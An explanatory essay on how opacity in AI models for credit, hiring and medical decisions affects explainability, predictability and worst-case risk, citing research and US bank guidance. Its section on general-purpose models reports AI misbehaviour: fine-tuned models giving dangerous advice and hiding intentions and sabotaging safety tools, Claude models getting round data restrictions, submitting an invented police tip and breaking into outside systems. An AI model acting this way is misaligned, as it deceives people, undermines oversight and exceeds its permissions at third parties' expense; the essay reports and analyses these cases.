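# Explainability, predictability and downside risk in black-box AI models used for consequential decisions

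## What makes a model a black box, and how does explaining it differ from predicting it?

A black-box, or opaque, model is a computer model that people cannot follow from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use such models to help make consequential decisions, which materially affect a person's access to things such as credit, work, housing, health care or public benefits, though statutes differ on which decisions count. Many black-box models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple arithmetic units. A training program adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights or parameters, until its outputs fit past examples.

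People who judge the risk of such a model care about two of its properties. Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a model gave an output. Predictability is the degree to which people can tell in advance how a model will behave, or whether its output will be valid, meaning correct, safe or otherwise fit for its purpose. Both bear on downside risk, which is the likelihood and size of bad outcomes, especially the rare and severe ones that don't show up in an average. A model that has one of these properties often lacks the other.

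### One loan application, two models

Suppose a bank uses a points scorecard to refuse someone a loan, and a reviewer wants to know whether the refusal was sound. The applicant has missed no payments in two years (40 points), has held an account for four years (10 points) and moved house last spring (minus 15 points). The total is 35, and the bank requires at least 40. In a minute, the reviewer can read from the card why the bank refused this applicant and how it scores others. Without the move, the same applicant would have scored 50 and received the loan. Every other applicant who has just moved also loses 15 points. Savings are not on the card, so they cannot change anyone's total. The card does not show whether people who have just moved repay less often, so the reviewer would need repayment records to check that.

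Real lenders use cards much like this one. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau with data on about 68 million people, introduced a new score in March 2026 that adds up points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. Consumers can calculate their own scores (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*), and critics can dispute specific criteria. SCHUFA says the criteria do not include age, origin, sex or name (Biallo, 2026), but they do include the age of a person's oldest credit card, which puts a 22-year-old at a disadvantage.

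Machine learning can also produce a scorecard. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes an algorithm called RiskSLIM. It searches for the set of whole-number points between −10 and 10 that best fits past outcomes, with a penalty for every extra line on the card.

Now suppose the bank had fed the same application to a large neural network, which put the chance of default at 31%, above the bank's limit of 20%. If the reviewer has the application, the network's design and all of its weights, they can repeat each multiplication and arrive at 31% again. But no single weight represents having moved house. The move enters the first layer as a number, is combined there with all the other numbers, and the results pass through many further layers. The reviewer can delete the move from the application, run the network again and get,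 say, 24%, but this shows the effect of the deletion only for this applicant. For somebody with a higher income and an older account, the same deletion might lower the figure by one point, or raise it, and the reviewer would have to run that case too to find out.

The scorecard is a transparent model, meaning its form is simple enough for a person to read how each input affects the output. Short decision trees and additive models, whose score is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, are also transparent. Transparency comes in degrees. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, rates common methods on a five-point scale of interpretability and gives linear regression 5, decision trees 4 and neural networks 1. Those ratings are expert judgment, not measurements, but the ordering is uncontroversial. Transparency also depends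 on a model's size. Wetzel and colleagues note that decision trees become harder to read when a program combines many small ones, and Rudin points out that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A scorecard with 400 lines would therefore be too long for a person to follow as a whole, despite its simple form.

When a model is opaque, people usually rely instead on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards. The reviewer who deleted the house move and ran the network again was producing a crude one. More elaborate methods fit a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the original model's behaviour.

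### Complexity and secrecy

A model can be opaque because it is secret or because it is too complicated to understand. A reviewer might have to ask for something different in each case, and solving one problem does not solve the other. Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the formula. Rudin cites evidence that the formula is nonetheless not complicated, in which case a judge could probably understand it if allowed to see it.

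Outsiders who can inspect a complicated model at least know its input variables and its form, and they can examine it piece by piece. If a model is secret, they may be unable to run even one test case, however simple the model is. Rudin adds that secrecy gives owners a reason to make their models more complicated, because a rival could work out a very short formula from its outputs.

SCHUFA's old credit scoring formula was both secret and complex. In 2022 the company released an online simulator covering 1,800 combinations of answers, which was supposed to make its scoring understandable, but it kept the formula secret, according to Basic Thinking's *Score Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022). The score in use before March 2026 drew on 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*. Publishing that formula would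 still have left consumers with too many criteria to make sense of easily. The new score is understandable because SCHUFA cut the criteria to twelve and published them.

A developer can publish every weight of a large neural network, and readers will still be unable to say why it refused a loan. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand any part of it but there are far too many parts, or when the developer retrains it so often that each review is out of date before it is finished. It is opaque in principle when nobody can understand it, including the developer. Training sets the weights automatically, and no one may know what the resulting patterns correspond to. Wood and Rebera think virtually all models trained on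 large datasets are opaque in both ways. Opacity in principle is probably not always permanent, because one of the reasons they give for it is mathematics that nobody has worked out yet.

Opacity also depends on the observer. Wetzel and colleagues define a black box by what its observer does not know, so a formula that a credit bureau's statistician easily understands may be a black box to the bank clerk who has to defend it to a customer.

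### What a test covers

Every model has an intended scope, which is the uses, populations and conditions its makers built and tested it for. An out-of-scope case is one that falls outside that scope, including one that differs from the training and testing data. For example, if a bank built its card using data on salaried employees, a freelance musician is an out-of-scope case.

Training data are the past cases to which a program fits the model. A held-out test measures the finished model on cases its makers kept out of training. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) includes this separation in its definition of test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in these datasets and the cases the model is used on.

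Data can shift even when nobody changes the model. The previous generation of SCHUFA scores dated from 2016, and SCHUFA says that people now take out more very small loans and use price-comparison sites more. A customer who changed electricity supplier every year may have been unusual in the older data but is quite ordinary now. A good result on a held-out test is evidence about people who resemble those in the test. It is also an average, so it can hide errors concentrated in a small group. A model could be right about 97 applicants in 100 and still be wrong about nearly every recent widow whose accounts were in her husband's name.

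### Why did it do that, and what will it do next?

If a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel to its destination, engineers might work out exactly what went wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a separate research field for predicting AI failures, argues that it matters more whether anyone could have foreseen the failure before the robot set off. A correct explanation afterward comes too late for that delivery, and it may not help with later ones if the cause was peculiar to one street.

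Other writers also distinguish explaining a model from predicting it. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability by how well people can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" They stress that correct outputs, as well as errors, can be unpredictable, since an output can follow logically from how a system works and still be one that nobody expected. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a United Nations study of military AI, likewise treats predictability and understandability as two requirements.

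An explanation of one decision may do little to help predict the next. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, describes a typical mortgage refusal letter, which cites a low credit score, high debts relative to income and insufficient collateral. The paper calls this "rationale explainability" and distinguishes it from "model explainability", a full account of how all the factors combined. It argues that the first is usually enough, and that a human loan officer could not supply the second either. That is a fair argument for an applicant who wants to correct an error or do better next time. The letter's reasons are much less useful to a reviewer who has to predict how the model will treat the next thousand applicants, because three leading reasons without their weights do not determine the next decision.

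Debevoise also argues that people cannot trace language models' decisions partly because the models are random, so the same input usually produces similar but different outputs. This confuses predictability with explainability. A developer can reduce the randomness until the same question nearly always gets the same answer, but the network will be just as hard to interpret.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates predictability with a drawing of six imaginary systems, A to F, that drive cars on roads with varying amounts of winding and fog. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%. System A's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a simple curve with that one input predicts them well. B's failures can be predicted in the same way from fog, while predicting C's and D's requires both inputs. The failures of E and F may follow no pattern at all, and if they do, a simple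 formula based on winding and fog can't capture it. A passenger with a map can therefore decide when to let A drive, but knows only that E fails fairly often, not when it will fail.

The paper turns this into a definition. In its simplest form, the unpredictability $\mathbb{Q}$ of a system is the error that remains after the best available forecaster has done its work:

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p}\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\left[\,S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big)\right]$$

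Here $i$ is the case, $s$ the system and $u$ the user. $\hat{p}$ is a forecast of the validity $V$ of the outcome, $v$ is the validity that results, and $S$ is a penalty for the gap between them. $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the family of forecasting methods that someone can use with a budget $b$ of data, computing power or input facts. One common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If every trip either succeeds or fails, a passenger who knows only the average and forecasts 62.5% each time will have a mean penalty of about 0.23, compared with zero for perfect forecasts.

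Under this definition, predictability depends on the forecaster. System C is hard to predict for someone who looks only at the map but easy for someone who also checks the weather. A predictable system can still perform badly, since a car that crashes on every trip has an unpredictability of zero. A buyer wants both good average performance and foreseeable failures.

The formula does not require anyone to understand how the system works. Opacity tends to make prediction harder, and Wood and Rebera are right that users cannot predict opaque systems as reliably or rule out particular behaviours. But explainability and predictability occur in every combination.

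A published scorecard is explainable, and anyone with the card and the facts can also predict the score. A customer can calculate the total before the bank asks for it, but that doesn't show that the score is right about them.

The same scorecard can be explainable and still surprise people. Between March and May 2026, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints about the new SCHUFA score from its members' advice centres. In vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a consumer who regularly compares prices complains of losing points for changing provider. This person knew the reason, but it conflicted with ordinary good sense about money. Another, with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, felt wronged by a score of 695. vzbv selected striking cases, so they do not show how common such surprises are. Some complainants also said that SCHUFA had answered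 their questions only in general terms, so a lack of explanation was part of the problem.

System A could be both opaque and predictable. If an unreadable neural network steered it, the forecast would be just as accurate, because it uses only the bends in the road.

During the California wildfires of 2018, people relied on an air quality model that they could neither explain nor predict. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recounts how Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a secret model from an outside company. Rudin's list of the harms of black boxes includes pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. A resident deciding whether to go outdoors could not look up how the model had arrived at its figure, and could not tell from the figure alone that they should distrust it that day.

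## Why is an opaque model harder to anticipate outside its intended scope?

A held-out test provides little information about how a model will treat people unlike those in it. Usually many different models fit the tested cases about equally well, and training returns one of them. Selecting a model by its test score doesn't account for how it behaves on other cases. People can read a transparent model to see how it would handle an unusual case, but if the model is opaque, they may not find out until such a case arrives.

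### Many models pass the same test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this problem, which they call underspecification. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models that a given design could produce, and let $R_P(f)$ be the average error of model $f$ on the population $P$ that supplied the training data. The models that are nearly as good as the best one form the set

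$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a difference in error too small to matter. (Other researchers call this a Rashomon set.) A training program that goes only by $R_P$ cannot tell the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ apart. Which one it returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it started from.

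D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic as their simplest example. A standard forecasting model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a patient stays infectious. In the first weeks cases grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with a $D$ of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.7 with a $D$ of 2 days. Both combinations fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population has the disease with the first and about 4.5% with the second. They found other combinations whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

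This epidemic model is about as transparent as a model can be and is still underspecified, but transparency makes the problem easier to catch. An epidemiologist who reads that $D$ is 10 can check whether patients stay infectious for ten days, much as doctors reading a pneumonia model noticed that it treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Nobody can check one weight among millions in a neural network this way.

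Even a readable model can be hard to anticipate outside its intended scope. The same paper built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. A linear model's coefficients are easy to read, but many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so the coefficients don't show which variant matters. The models performed about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their performance varied far more on everyone else. A model's score on the British group barely predicted its score on the others (rank correlation 0.135).

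The researchers trained the same neural network image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, all 50 copies scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation was more than twenty times larger. Two copies typically disagreed on half the photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, compared with a quarter of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

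In the paper's medical example, ten copies of a model that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of their last stage of training. Their scores varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the real frequency of disease to a similar degree, but their calibration differed markedly on the new one. A clinic that bought one of the ten and then switched to the new camera type could not have learned from the standard test how well calibrated its copy would be.

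### A model that recognised the hospital

Sometimes the wrong model scores better on the test. This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) gives the example of a program that recognises cars by the highway behind them. If nearly every car in the data is on a highway, the program will score very well but fail to recognise a car in a garage.

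The best-known medical case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested it on new X-rays from both systems and on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, which were not used in training. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

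The model scored 0.931 on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together and 0.815 on those from Indiana, partly because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861 on the combined set. The network could probably have used that rule, because the hospital was easy to recognise from the image. A similar network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both systems. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

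When the researchers tested the model on each of its own hospitals separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, no better than in Indiana. The 0.931 on the combined test was inflated and came largely from telling the two hospitals apart, so the lower score in Indiana does not show that the model got worse outside its own hospitals. At a threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model raised a false alarm for 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the combined test, compared with 77% both in Indiana and at the NIH alone.

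A second experiment provides better evidence that shortcuts do harm. Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how unevenly the cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the two training systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
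| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital was associated with pneumonia, the better the model did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. Someone choosing among these five models by their test scores at the training hospitals would have picked the one that scored lowest in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the gains at the training hospitals are not in doubt.

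Training at a single hospital would not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' portable X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use this difference to help predict it. The researchers noticed the scanner difference only by looking through the images by hand. The network had 6,963,081 parameters, and they wrote that the heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced it were inexact.

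Both papers are old, and their models are tiny by current standards. Increasing a model's size seems to reduce underspecification but not eliminate it. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their photograph test on a larger model with far more training data, and its copies still disagreed on 25% of the unusual images, compared with 9% of comparable ordinary ones. Researchers have since studied whether people could predict what a model will do on new cases by looking inside it.

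### Looking inside to predict behaviour

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to judge strings of parentheses. Every training string either was properly nested, like (())(), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore get every answer right by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The two rules give different answers only on strings such as ))((, which have equal counts but aren't properly nested.

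All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On 1,000 separating strings, 66 models accepted every one, as a pure counter would, and 28 rejected at least nine in ten. Most fell in between. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples could move a model's score by more than 90 percentage points.

On the new strings, the answers of eighteen models depended only on the first symbol. The models could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, where it would have given many wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models suppressed it on familiar data. If so, no amount of testing on familiar cases would have revealed it.

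The researchers then tried to predict each model's rule by watching it process only familiar strings. They looked at its attention heads, components that set how much the model draws on each earlier symbol. Some heads tracked the places where closing marks outnumbered opening ones, which is what someone checking the nesting would look for. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

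A model's training settings, such as its number of layers, predicted its rule even better than the heads did, with an AUC of 0.95 against 0.85. But when the researchers held out all models with a particular combination of settings, the settings predicted those models' rules little better than chance (0.54), while the heads still reached 0.73. Looking inside a model was therefore most useful when it was unlike any already tested. A second experiment, on 79 models that turn English statements into questions, gave a similar result of 0.76.

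Disabling attention made models with one common type of head follow the nesting rule more closely. The presence of these heads was a sign that a model would check nesting, but the heads interfered with the checking. An explanation that the heads carried out the rule would therefore have predicted the model's behaviour correctly despite being wrong about the mechanism.

It's unclear how much of this applies to a lending or hiring model. Li and colleagues knew in advance which two rules to look for, and they had hundreds of sibling models to compare. A bank usually has one model and no list of the rules it might be following. The researchers also expect useful structure to be harder to find outside synthetic tasks. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of much of the field, which relies on simplified tasks and small models that may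 reveal little about realistic use.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an interpretation of a model should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict failures before they happen. Its example is a translation model that makes every doctor male. Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, and a researcher finds a unit in the network that activates for "doctor". The unit might represent the profession or the gender, and only a case that separates the two, such as a female doctor, can show which it is. An interpretation can therefore be underspecified in the same way as the model it describes.

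Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods against the three criteria, and none meets all three. They rate attention patterns as meeting none. That seems too harsh for prediction, given the parentheses experiment, though one success on toy problems is only a modest exception.

### General-purpose models

The intended scope of an X-ray model is easy to state, but a general-purpose language model answers questions on almost anything. Companies often fine-tune such a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples for their own use, and then test it on that use.

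Betley and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* how much such a test can miss. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, sometimes giving dangerous advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions, while the original model never did. This wider change did not appear when the training examples instead showed users asking for flawed code for a security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so a reviewer who looked only at the code would have had no warning of the wider change.

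A follow-up published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025 used the company's real coding exercises. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools without being trained or instructed to. The experiments show that a change in one narrow skill can alter behaviour in areas a company would have no obvious reason to test. However, they were designed to look for problems, and they don't measure how often ordinary fine-tuning has such effects.

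Surprises also occur outside experiments on misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models ran commands on an outside server, got around restrictions on data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

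On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing. Through a police tip form, it submitted an invented account of seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter treated the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives.

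Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

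This is one incident, and better instructions might have prevented it. But it resembles underspecification in that many actions fit the instructions, and the people who wrote them did not foresee which one the model would take.

### Would wider testing be enough?

A good deal of evidence supports the view that the remedy is more testing, with no need to understand the model. Zech and colleagues exposed the inflated score by testing at another hospital, and they recommend trials at varied sites. D'Amour and colleagues found the retinal problem by trying a new camera, and they call for stress tests, which check a model under deliberately chosen conditions. Outside testing also showed that Epic's widely used sepsis model performed much worse than the company had reported. Interpretability has a weaker practical record. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which plain prompting and fine-tuning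 often beat interpretability methods at steering language models.

For a model with a narrow job, the critic may be mostly right, because a hospital network can collect X-rays from every scanner it owns and test the model on each. But a good result on one stress test may not carry over to another. Among the 50 copies of the image classifier, D'Amour and colleagues detected no correlation between a copy's score on one kind of image damage and its score on another. A bank that tests its model on freelancers has therefore learned little about how the model treats recent immigrants, and if it retrains the model, it has to repeat both tests. Combinations of traits make testing harder still, because twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant have more than a million possible combinations, and any test will miss most of them.

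Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access but had been connected by a configuration error. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some in which the model had been online, including one that contained the fourth incident. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about the value of searching widely, but both searches took place after the break-ins.

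Some shortcuts would go undetected even if a model were tested at every hospital in the country. Zech and colleagues point out that patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest tube, the standard treatment, by the time of their X-ray. A model could learn to detect the tube and score well everywhere, yet miss collapsed lungs in emergency room patients who haven't been treated. Testers can catch this by collecting X-rays taken before treatment, but only if they think of the tube as a possible shortcut. If a transparent model used the tube, they would see it listed among the inputs.

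## How does opacity change an estimate of the worst outcomes?

The unusual cases that a test leaves out may be a small share of a model's decisions and still account for most of its downside risk. When the model is opaque, it is hard to estimate an upper limit on how often it gets those cases wrong.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose a bank is choosing between two lending models. One makes a mistake in 1% of cases, and each mistake costs the bank 10. The other makes a mistake in only 0.1% of cases, but each costs 100. The bank loses an average of 0.1 per case with either model, so if it compared only the averages, it would have no reason to prefer one.

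Now suppose the bank ranks 100,000 decisions by how much they cost and looks at the worst 100, or 0.1%. With the small-error model, each of those decisions cost 10. With the large-error model, each cost 100. The mean loss over a chosen share of the worst cases is the expected shortfall. If $\alpha$ is that share, then

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q(u)\,du$$

where $q(u)$ is the loss at the point in the ranking where a share $u$ of all cases is worse. The result depends heavily on the choice of $\alpha$:

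| Cases averaged | Small-error model | Large-error model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Worst 0.1% | 10 | 100 |

The worst 1% of the large-error model's decisions includes 100 mistakes and 900 harmless decisions, so averaging over them makes the two models look identical again. A bank has to average over a smaller share of the worst outcomes to see the difference. A single percentile can be more misleading than the average. At the 99.5th percentile, the small-error model loses 10 and the large-error model loses nothing, so the model with the more severe failures appears safer.

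NIST's *Measure*, a guide to applying the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, recommends looking beyond averages across test cases and concentrating on pockets of failure that could be damaging. But there is very little data on these failures, since the worst 0.1% of a 3,000-case test is only three cases.

### What a clean test rules out

Often a test finds no severe errors at all. That doesn't mean the true rate is zero, but it does put a limit on how high the rate can plausibly be. If a model makes a severe error with probability $p$ in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

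$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model makes no severe errors in n tests, the 95% upper bound on its severe error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty runs of 3,000 tests would be clean. The true rate may be far lower, but a bank would need 30,000 clean tests to show that it was below one in 10,000. A single severe error among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

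The formula doesn't require understanding the model, so a tester can apply it as easily to an opaque model as to a scorecard. But the test cases must be a random sample of the cases the model will face, and this requirement causes most of the difficulty. The tests also have to be independent. If a bank took 300 real applications and made ten slightly different versions of each, it might have the equivalent of only 300 tests, which would give a bound of 1%. If the developer kept adjusting the model until it passed the same 3,000 cases, the result would provide very little evidence about how the model performs on new cases.

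Testers must also be able to recognise a severe error when it happens. In lending, a bad loan may take years to default. A wrongful refusal may never show up in the records as an error, because the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

### When 2% of cases are out of scope

The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose a bank's model has passed 3,000 clean tests on salaried employees, and 2% of its live applicants are people unlike anyone in the test. Let $u$ be the highest rate of severe error among those applicants that a reviewer cannot rule out. The ceiling on the overall rate is then

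$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times u$$

If the model is opaque and the reviewer knows nothing about how it treats these applicants, $u$ is 100%. If the model is transparent and reading it lets the reviewer rule out severe error for 90% of the applicants, $u$ is 10%.

| What the reviewer knows about the out-of-scope 2% | Ceiling on severe errors | Per 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (opaque model) | 2.1% | about 2,100 |
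| No severe error in nine tenths of them (transparent model) | 0.3% | about 300 |

If each severe error causes a loss of 100 and other decisions cause none, the ceiling on expected shortfall over the worst 1% of decisions is 100 for the opaque model and about 30 for the transparent one. More testing on salaried employees would hardly help, because running 30,000 clean tests instead of 3,000 would lower the ceiling on the opaque model's severe error rate only from 2.10% to 2.01%.

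These figures are upper bounds, not forecasts. The opaque and transparent models might both make ten severe errors in 100,000 decisions. Reading a model changes which outcomes the reviewer can rule out, but not how the model behaves.

The assumption that the reviewer knows nothing is also extreme. If the bank could randomly sample just 30 out-of-scope applicants and the opaque model made no severe errors on them, the rule of three would lower $u$ to about 10%, the same value as for the transparent model after the reviewer reads it. The combined ceiling would then depend on two 95% bounds, and the chance that both hold could be as low as 90%. Opacity therefore adds much less to the ceiling than the table suggests for a group that the bank can identify and sample, such as freelancers. It adds most when nobody can collect the cases in advance, either because they involve a kind of job or a government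 payment scheme that doesn't exist yet, or because nobody has thought of them.

The 2% is a guess too, because out-of-scope applicants aren't labelled as such, and their share can change quickly. If a recession raised it to 10%, the ceilings would be about 10,100 severe errors per 100,000 decisions for the opaque model and 1,100 for the transparent one.

The nine-tenths figure is the weakest assumption because it depends on the reviewer being right. Even readable models, such as the linear ones that predicted eye pressure, can perform unevenly on new groups. If the reviewer were wrong about one in ten of the applicants they cleared, the transparent model's ceiling would rise from 300 to about 480.

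A count of errors doesn't show whether they would come one at a time or all together. Loan officers who work separately tend to make different mistakes, but a model that mishandles one freelancer's loan application will probably mishandle others in the same way. If several banks use it, they will all make the same mistake at once.

### How US agencies treat risk they cannot measure

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the same framework, lists "inscrutability" among the obstacles to measuring AI risk. It attributes inscrutability to limited explainability, poor documentation, or uncertainties inherent in the system. It also cautions that failing to measure a risk does not imply that it is either high or low, which is the right way to read the 2.1% above. In *Measure*, NIST advises organisations to write down which risks they will not or cannot measure, and why. This modest step would stop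 a bank from reporting the 0.1% from its clean tests as though it covered everybody. NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation, but says development and deployment should stop where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. It is now revising the framework.

Banks have more specific guidance. In April 2026 three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It divides model risk into inherent risk and materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model itself and rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. Materiality depends on what the bank uses the model for and how much business depends on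 it. A complicated model needs little attention if nobody relies on it. Even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

The agencies warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty, and they advise banks to do further analysis first. They also recognise that checking a model's theory is impractical for some models, and accept "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. Interpretability measures are tools that show, for example, which inputs influenced an output. In benchmarking, the bank runs a second model on the same cases and compares the results, which doesn't explain how either model produced them.

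Benchmarking a model against other models may still be useful here. Because of underspecification, models that agree on familiar cases often disagree on unfamiliar ones, so a disagreement is an easily obtained warning that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since two models trained on the same records may have learned the same shortcut.

The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance covers vendors' products even when the vendor keeps the code secret, but it excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending payments. If a bank used a large language model to assess loan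 applications, its most opaque model would therefore fall outside the main guidance on model risk.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, promised that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that the federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

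The OCC (2026) addressed part of this gap in November with a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. It calls these systems "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order uses for AI in general. The framework lets a bank classify a system by the consequences of failure, its authority to act and the degree of human oversight, instead of by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

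This is reasonable when nobody can estimate the probability of failure, because a bank can still limit what each failure costs, for instance by capping the size of loans that the model may approve. Explainability is still one of the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The OCC also recognises that opacity can make it harder to detect when a system is breaking the rules. The summary notes that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. Like the April guidance, the framework sets no enforceable standards.

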